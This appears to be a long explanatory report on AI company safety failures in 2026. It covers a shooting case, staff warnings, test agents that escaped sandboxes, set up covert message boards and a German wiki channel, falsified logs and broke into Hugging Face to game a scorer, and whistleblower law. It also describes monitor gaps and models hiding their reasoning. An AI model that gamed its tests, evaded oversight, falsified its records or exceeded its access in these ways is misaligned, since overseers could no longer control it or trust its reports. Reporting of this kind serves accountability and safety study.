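Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February. He and three other ministers were disappointed that the company brought no substantial new safety measures, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation. In the letter that followed two days later, O'Leary explained the new criteria and promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and referrals to local support for people in distress.

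Eby called these changes "cold comfort" and asked for a national reporting standard, so that companies would not set their own thresholds. Taylor Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, had already urged ministers to bring chatbots under a planned law on harmful online content. Geist's warning also applies to Eby's proposal, since a legal minimum would probably encourage cautious companies to report more people than the law required.

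Solomon spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by video on 4 March. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that he wanted the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year. Solomon said that Altman had agreed to apply the new criteria to old cases. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed the call but not that promise. A completed review would show how many other people went unreported to the police because of the old threshold.

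In April, Solomon announced that Canada's AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report. He did not directly say whether the online harms bill would cover chatbots (CityNews, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026).

### The lawsuits and the chat logs

Altman apologised to the town in a public letter in April. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to DW, and Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Families and survivors filed seven lawsuits in the United States that month. People who had been at the school filed thirty more at the start of September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation.

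On 21 September the province itself sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. It wants damages, including the cost of a replacement school, and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province also objects to how ChatGPT replied to the user, and blames a guideline in the Model Spec that told models to "assume best intentions". Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history.

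Mother Jones magazine obtained some of the conversations. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) summarises the magazine's two articles, which reported that ChatGPT had advised the user on weapons and on how to avoid its safeguards. If that is accurate, the company's failure went beyond the decision about the police, because its product was helping someone evade the system the reviewers depended on.

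In November OpenAI asked the judge to throw out the suits and keep the chat records sealed. It argues that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment free speech protection as books and video games, according to McIntyre (2026) in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. By then the province's government had lost an election, and Sharma, who was leaving office, asked the incoming premier to continue the case.

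CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the conversations released, with narrow redactions for material such as tactical advice and instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons for secrecy, but Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for it and that the province opposed it. Outsiders may be able to compare the June 2025 messages with OpenAI's threshold. The order does not release the company's internal discussion of those messages or decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

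## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: staff warnings about testing and releasing models

Some months before OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The New York Times saw the messages and described them at the end of September, in a story republished by the Indian newspaper DT Next.

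A year earlier, the testers of GPT-4o had only a feeling that something was off, but these two employees described a gap that an executive could have confirmed by asking which tests were monitored.

According to the Times, OpenAI ignored the two employees, but by its own account the executives answered them and put the schedule first. Such an answer is stronger evidence about a company than silence, because it shows that someone read the email. Robbie Miller's email at Uber may have gone unread.

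The Times saw the emails, so the exchange is well supported. The claim that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards depends on the two workers, who spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss the subject. The story does not quote the emails, name the executives who replied or give a date. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the story discloses.

Two employees also told the Times that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and had asked about vulnerabilities in software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said managers had brushed these questions aside or acted on them too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. His published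 reply does not dispute the emails.

Outside researchers described a similar reception. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September a non-profit group, the Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, who works there, said the report stalled in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI. Pusateri said OpenAI had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised.

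### Security complaints since 2022

Reuters reported in early November that some staff had complained about OpenAI's security even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In the version that NDTV published, five people familiar with the matter said employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

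These employees mainly feared theft. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared store, so anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher, wrote an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Later in 2023 a hacker from outside the company stole information about GPT-4, and Aschenbrenner then sent the memo to some of the directors. The company said the hacker reached only Slack channels open to all staff.

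Reuters published its report weeks after federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. No court has tested the charge, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters. If he did use the tool this way, it is the kind of misuse employees had worried about.

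Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, the closed-off environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work and did not always test the changes for security problems. The three people feared that outsiders could get in, but in the July break-in, models under test escaped from the sandboxes. Regular reviews might have found some of the weaknesses involved, though OpenAI says the models also exploited previously unknown flaws in another company's software.

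Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Reuters that the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in security. She said its recent actions "show that program doing its job". OpenAI said it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores and "now" regularly reviews its internal tools. The word "now" fits the three people's account of the past. One of Reuters' sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August.

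Management had reasons besides competition to resist tighter controls. OpenAI and Anthropic try to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and helps people build on one another's ideas. But Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, thought competition was decisive, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

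In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran many copies of them as agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task step by step. The agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with one another, but they found a way to leave each other messages. They also got onto the internet, where they collected login details that other people had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts other people's models and datasets, using these login details and flaws in the company's software.

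About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with another research group, Redwood Research, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

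The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to cybersecurity tests. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that an attack on a hospital or a bank could have done much more harm.

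OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI realised its agents were responsible on 20 July, after other agents had attacked its systems and set off an alarm. Those other agents were not involved in the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so the discovery depended a good deal on luck.

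### What better monitoring could have caught

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem before July. OpenAI set out the sequence in a technical report on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions no halt |
| 27 June | An alarm showed agents probing the internal network, and responders traced this to the hacking test and the message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
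| 5 July | Agents had overloaded a shared service and taken control of it | Took the service offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had suffered a break-in | Asked whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and told the company |

After the repairs in early July, OpenAI believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what the message board meant, although colleagues had known about it since May. Agents had set up a new message board within about a day of the restart.

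The decision of 27 June was probably easier to defend at the time. The test was meant to measure how well models could attack software, so the staff on call may have expected to see attacks. They could not have known that the agents would later attack a real company. But they knew that the agents were communicating through an unapproved channel and using it to move through the network, which was not part of the test.

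The two employees had asked for closer monitoring, and OpenAI's findings support their request. A model that reasons before acting writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, which software can scan for signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI already scanned this text, but mainly when its staff used models to write code, and much less in research and testing. It has since extended the scanning, and claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

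METR's findings make this claim plausible. The agents often wrote openly about cheating. One noted that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" but continued because other agents were doing it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Some agents tried to falsify the record of their actions, and METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. But the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, so software that read it would have had plenty to flag.

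The claim is still OpenAI's assessment of its own system, made after the company had studied the incident in detail. Recognising a known attack is easier than spotting a new one, and nobody outside OpenAI has published a repeat of the test. METR did not check the claim. Its investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and it did not see the company's report before publication. METR's investigators also had only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts.

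In a later report, dated 22 October, METR did examine OpenAI's internal monitoring as it worked up to 21 July. Portfolio reports that the researchers found the monitoring incomplete, with flaws that could let agents get round both the restrictions and the automatic monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed most of the flaws, but METR has not verified this. So extending OpenAI's spring monitoring to every test might not have been enough. The two employees were probably right that the company was watching too little, but its existing tools were also weaker than they should have been.

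On 27 June the alarm worked and responders traced the cause correctly, but the test went on. OpenAI has since changed its rule and now expects staff woken by an alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule the June test should have been paused, because responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. It is not known whether the two employees had also asked for a rule like this.

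Acting in May might have done more good than acting in June, because the message board first appeared while OpenAI was still training the models. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. In one run, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward. Some of the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been in training while the first one was open. A warning during training could have led OpenAI to correct the training, not just stop one test.

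Besides monitoring, another possible remedy was to remove the tasks that no model had ever solved, which would have reduced the incentive to cheat. There were 198 such tasks out of 898, and METR notes that the test's designers thought many might be impossible. These tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also run the test without many of the safeguards in its public products, to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that the product version's instructions and controls could make attacks on systems outside the test more than 100 times rarer.

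People outside the company had raised a related concern in February. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that his group had warned OpenAI that it might have skipped safeguards its own policy required for models in heavy internal use. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them. OpenAI replied that its policy required the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which this model had not shown it could do. After the break-in, Johnson asked, "where are the safeguards now".

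He and other specialists also thought that the July attack met the policy's definition of "critical" risk, the level at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development until it had defined adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that OpenAI did not answer this directly. Johnson conceded that the definition was open to argument, since it requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels". He and the other critics had no access to OpenAI's tests and argued from its published policy. They and the two employees all worried about oversight of internal models, which suggests that people in different positions could see the gap.

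### Models withdrawn and training paused

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of internal research models behind most of the attack, though it found and shut down another version on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. OpenAI had trained this model to persist at long tasks. The company values that persistence but concluded that it had made the cheating worse. It allows such models back into use case by case, in a restricted environment with monitoring, network limits and human review.

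A month later the company was still pausing some model work and had delayed its next major model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that in September its latest model had broken through the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review of past activity found other, unnoticed cases of unauthorised access. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and the following Monday it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns.

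The September failures may also weaken OpenAI's claim about its new monitoring. If any of the unnoticed cases happened after the company expanded its monitoring in the summer, the new system was less reliable than OpenAI suggested in August. If they were all older, they show only how much the earlier system missed.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest published example from 2026 of OpenAI holding back a product after a staff warning. It also reversed the executives' answer a few months earlier, when they put the release schedule first. The Times does not describe what the researchers reported or whom they told. By September they probably had stronger evidence, since OpenAI's agents had already broken into real organisations. The company was also under much greater pressure, because Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents.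 The staff warnings may have mattered a great deal or only strengthened a decision that was already likely.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November that the company had also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model in order to strengthen its safeguards. In Portfolio's summary, the spokesperson did not name the model or link the delay to a particular staff warning. Anthropic had its own reasons for caution, as it was one of several companies, including Google and Meta, to disclose that models had escaped from tests and attacked outside systems.

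These delays show that both companies can stop work when they want to. It is harder to tell how often employees ask for a pause and are refused, because refusals seldom become public unless someone leaks them.

### The German wiki

OpenAI was slower to disclose some incidents than to stop the models involved. In early September the public learned that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months communicating privately on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two outside researchers found about 15,000 of the agents' edits by searching the internet. OpenAI already knew about the incident, which dated from May, but had not disclosed it.

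After the Hugging Face attack, Democratic members of Congress Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). New York State Assembly member Alex Bores then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union.

A company may have good reason to withhold details during an investigation, especially details that would help other attackers. It has less reason not to confirm that an incident happened, particularly when the agents have left thousands of edits on a public website. Secrecy also makes staff warnings harder to assess. If lawmakers had known in July about the wiki and the message board, they could have asked whether the attack was an isolated accident or part of a pattern that employees had already noticed.

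OpenAI was more open about the Hugging Face attack itself. It gave METR about 1,300 transcripts, invited the investigators back twice for further work and published its staff's decision to let the June test continue. It also admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But its report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents, as Forlini noted. METR could describe those instructions only in general terms, though it said the agents were told to use one particular flaw and warned that other methods would fail.

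### Employees who spoke in public

Some employees had lost confidence in internal reporting well before 2026. In June 2024 current and former staff of leading AI companies argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn*, that the companies' financial interests could weaken oversight. According to Portfolio, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both left OpenAI, wrote to Californian policymakers in August 2024 that GPT-4 had gone into use in India in breach of the company's internal safety procedures. Saunders told a US Senate hearing the following month that OpenAI had repeatedly put speed ahead of thorough testing.

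The complaint about India concerned a specific launch and rule, so an investigator with access to the company's records could check it. Many of the warnings in 2026 were broader.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after four months. He wrote on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems act as their developers intend, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling systems far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another research leader,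 thought more senior employees tended to be more worried.

Coxon had little to gain financially. In Axios' *Scoop*, he said that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. This counters the suspicion that staff who issue such warnings exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to raise their company's value. It is evidence that he was sincere, but not that his forecast is accurate.

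Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried that a company under pressure to race would "have to cut corners" in the future. No company record can confirm or refute that forecast in advance. The two OpenAI employees claimed in their emails that something was missing from the tests, which can be partly checked against later reports on the Hugging Face attack. Axios described the warnings as vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought that Congress should take them seriously because the people making them had seen models that outsiders had not.

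Joe Benton, who was leaving Anthropic's safety team, wrote on 11 September that competition pushed companies to spend less on safety than they should. Later that month, Reuters reported that current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind thought the companies were rushing to build systems that improve themselves. The researchers said that people who develop new models get more recognition than colleagues who urge caution. That would discourage employees from raising concerns even if no one forbade it, much as naviHealth's targets made case managers reluctant to ask for longer stays. Kokotajlo told Reuters that several former colleagues had contacted him privately since the Hugging Face attack to share their worries.

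### Axios's report of 24 November

On 24 November Axios reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release models still in development, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. The report relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...* summarises their main claims. Some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. In some tests, controlling the models had been difficult or even impossible. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

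One researcher predicted that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". That future danger depends on companies continuing to make models much smarter, whereas the claims about hidden reasoning concern existing models.

Portfolio's story draws on more than two dozen sources, a large number for a story about internal disputes, so one disgruntled person is unlikely to have invented it. But like the nurses' focus groups, these accounts don't show how many colleagues agree. Portfolio describes the sources as people familiar with the internal discussions, so some may not have worked on the models.

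Portfolio also notes that the report contains no measurements showing whether the models had become harder to control or under what conditions the safeguards had failed. A test built to provoke deception may produce it often without showing how the model behaves in ordinary work. Outsiders would need the test's design and results to tell a serious loss of control from a deliberately extreme experiment.

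The claim about hidden reasoning matters because OpenAI now depends heavily on reading its models' reasoning. In research published in March 2025, the company found that a monitor able to read a model's chain of thought caught more cheating than one that saw only its actions. It also found that a model punished too heavily in training for suspicious reasoning may keep cheating but learn to leave the evidence out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down what they were doing, so OpenAI can plausibly claim that its present system would have caught them. If Axios's sources are right about newer models, the same system would catch less, and a month without alerts would be weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

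A spokesperson for OpenAI said that its new safety rules might delay some launches. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us," and argued that a model is not safe just because only the company's own staff can use it. The sources agree on this point, and the July attack involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. In the published summaries, neither company confirmed or denied what the sources said about particular models.

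Casar, who had written to OpenAI in the summer, responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Testimony to Congress would let lawmakers ask which models the employees had seen and what the tests had measured. Eight days before the Axios report, OpenAI had announced that four outside evaluators could examine its internal models and safety systems, though with limited access and no guarantee that all their findings would become public.

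## Reporting channels and legal protection

When two OpenAI employees told executives in 2026 that the company was not properly monitoring its model tests, OpenAI already had a written procedure for such concerns. In the version it published that January, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern and expects managers to escalate problems promptly.

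### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI staff and contractors can take a concern to a manager, the Compliance team or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. According to OpenAI (2026), the line opened in April 2024 and operates around the clock. Compliance runs it and can exchange messages with the person reporting without learning who they are. The next steps depend on how OpenAI classifies the report.

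| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, intentional breach of AI safety policy | Unsafe model behaviour, weak monitoring, gaps in launch checks |
| Who handles it | Compliance, Employee Relations, Legal or Security | Compliance, with subject experts |
| Formal investigation | Yes | No |
| Promised timing | Acknowledgement within two business days, update within 30 days | No deadline, but Compliance reports when the review ends |
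| Possible route to the board | Audit Committee, if the allegation is serious enough | Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate" |

The two employees' warning would probably have counted as an AI safety concern. Compliance would then have asked whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. If the executives had understood the warning and kept to the schedule anyway, Compliance could have ended the review without anyone outside the original decision judging whether the schedule was safe.

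OpenAI does not investigate every safety concern as possible misconduct, because colleagues often disagree about safety in good faith and such investigations would discourage debate. An employee who suspects that managers knowingly broke a safety policy can still report misconduct and get a formal investigation.

Employees may also go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first. OpenAI forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in a protected disclosure, which is a report that an employer may not legally punish someone for making. Talking to a journalist or a friend at another laboratory is usually not protected.

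In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about its models' internal designs, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The three had warned inside the company about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control. They said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI's promise about external reports would not obviously cover a conversation with an outside researcher, even one about safety, because the researcher is not a public authority.

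The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders, assessed the new policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It considered the policy the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company, but doubted that employees could enforce its promises. American employment contracts usually let either side end the job at any time, and a company policy seldom changes that. AIWI also found no right of appeal and no clear evidence that Compliance was independent of the executives whose decisions it might review.

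### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if the report concerns that officer. The officer also helps carry out the scaling policy, so may not be a neutral judge of complaints about it. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has publicly promised to monitor and review how well its reporting system works.

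Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two more channels, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. A tester worried about a danger the Responsible Scaling Policy does not address could use the forum, but the anonymous channel is for breaches of that policy.

Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Its staff come under Google's general code of conduct, which offers a helpline for suspected breaches of the law or company policy and allows reports to government agencies. That system is poorly suited to reports about a model that is dangerous but breaks no rule.

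Using an internal channel can be risky. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. About 75 per cent of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95 per cent of people in documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator. The groups differ, so this ratio is only a rough guide, but a higher risk is plausible because an employer cannot easily punish someone it does not know has reported.

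### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, organisations that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only known large frontier developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

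The law gives special protection to "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition could cover a small safety team or a large share of the staff, and a court may have to decide which. Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who can investigate. According to the text on FindLaw, the law protects reports of a breach of the state's rules for frontier developers or of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

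"Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning here. In Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, the danger must be that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
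- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 was not in force in June 2025, when some OpenAI staff wanted to warn the police about a violent user. Even if it had been, its catastrophic-risk protection would not have covered them, because the user killed eight people, fewer than the law's threshold, and carried out the attack herself rather than through an AI model acting on its own.

Staff who complained in 2026 about unmonitored tests might have had a better claim. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken that duty can report it to the authorities under California's general whistleblower law, which covers every industry (Counsel Stack, *California § 1102.5*). The employee would have to connect the missing monitoring to a promise in the company's framework.

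A large frontier developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The developer must send the person who made a report a monthly update on its investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. AIWI did not find the monthly updates or the quarterly reports in OpenAI's published policy, although the company may provide both in practice.

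An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but is protected from retaliation only with "reasonable cause" to believe in the danger. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly and have no protection if the company discovered their name. The Institute for Law & AI also points out that the state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial sum for such a company. A lawsuit would be a stronger deterrent, because a court can award damages and legal fees and order the employer to stop retaliating.

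Both California laws leave out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, published in Tech Policy Press, objects that lawful federal activity can still kill people, as atomic tests in Nevada did. The exclusion would matter to a developer's employee who feared how the military might use a model.

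### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers as well as developers, though the most important ones do not apply yet. For a high-risk system, such as one that helps decide who receives public benefits, Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the national authority.

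After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider. Under Article 73, the provider then has up to 15 days to report to the authority, ten days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

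Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the Act has extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, former employees, job applicants and contractors in public bodies and companies. An organisation with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If it later punishes the person who reported, it must prove that it did so for another reason.

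The directive is much broader than SB 53, since a hospital nurse or a benefits caseworker could qualify for protection. But it protects reports about breaches of law, and a caseworker who complains before December 2027 that an office has neglected Article 26 cannot cite a binding duty. It protects public disclosure, for example to a newspaper, only in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or an authority has failed to act on an earlier report.

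### New York, Congress and proposals to override state laws

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Workers there can also use the state's general whistleblower law, which the Institute for Law & AI considers broader than California's. The New York law covers contractors and protects warnings about significant harm to even one person.

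At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public, arising from the development, deployment or use of AI. Because the bill covers use, it could protect a nurse who reports such a danger from software the hospital bought from a vendor. Congress had not passed the bill by January 2026, when AIWI published its assessment.

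Congress could also weaken workers' protection by overriding state AI laws. Supporters of an override argue that developers release the same model in all 50 states, so the strictest state effectively legislates for the rest. They add that 50 sets of definitions and deadlines would burden start-ups more than large companies and might slow American firms in competing with China. President Trump took this side in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Earlier that year, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

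In autumn 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating became public. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and opposes the draft, reports that it would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. Only the commerce secretary could seek to halt model training, and would have to convince a federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic's fights with the Trump administration gave it reason to limit the administration's discretion. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

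A federal law could weaken whistleblower protection without mentioning whistleblowers. If it cancelled California's requirement that companies follow their published safety frameworks, an employee who reported that a company had ignored its framework would no longer be reporting a breach of state law. But a federal law that included Grassley's protections could help staff in states with weaker laws than California's.

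### Nurses, caseworkers and soldiers

American hospitals had to report harm from medical devices long before these AI laws existed. If a hospital learns that a device may have contributed to a patient's death, it must tell the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration within ten working days. It must also tell the manufacturer about a serious injury within the same period. It does not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. The hospital would not have had to report Adam Hart's refusal to give his patient fluids, a near miss if he was right, even if the sepsis software legally counted as a device.

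The table gives examples of the laws that might protect people in different jobs from retaliation.

| Person raising the concern | Possible protection | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer at a Californian AI developer | SB 53 and the state's general whistleblower law | Lawful dangers below the catastrophic threshold |
| Contractor testing the same developer's models | The developer's own policy | Both Californian laws cover only employees |
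| Nurse at a private Californian hospital | State laws on whistleblowing and patient care | No specific right to override AI advice |
| Australian federal welfare caseworker | Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 | No power to suspend the system |
| American soldier | Military Whistleblower Protection Act | Secret information must stay in authorised channels |

The laws written specifically for AI mainly help engineers. The EU's approach is an exception, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes. Nurses, caseworkers and soldiers depend on older laws that protect people who report broken rules or danger, whatever technology is involved. A union contract can add a right to be consulted, as it did for Melissa Beebe at UC Davis Health.

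Laws against retaliation protect people who raise concerns, but they don't require anyone to act on those concerns. Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt failed because senior officials did nothing useful with them, and a law against punishing her would not have forced them to reconsider how the scheme calculated debts.

### Traci Tamiko Eto's lawsuit against Mayo Clinic

Mayo Clinic, a large hospital system, hired Traci Tamiko Eto in December 2023 as director of research operations. MedCity News (2026) reports that she oversaw 36 employees and was responsible for aligning Mayo's practices with federal standards on AI. She sued Mayo in federal court in July 2026, alleging that it had retaliated against her for warning that its rush to use AI put patients' privacy and safety at risk. No court has ruled on her claims.

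The sequence below comes from her complaint, as Fierce Healthcare's *Former Mayo Clinic research director sues system over alleged retaliation* and Legal Reader's *Former Mayo Clinic Exec Files Lawsuit Alleging "Reckless" AI Use* describe it.

| Date | What Eto alleges |
|---|---|
| 2024 | She objected that Mayo had not properly reviewed how it removed identifying details from patient data, and her supervisor replied that a review would slow research |
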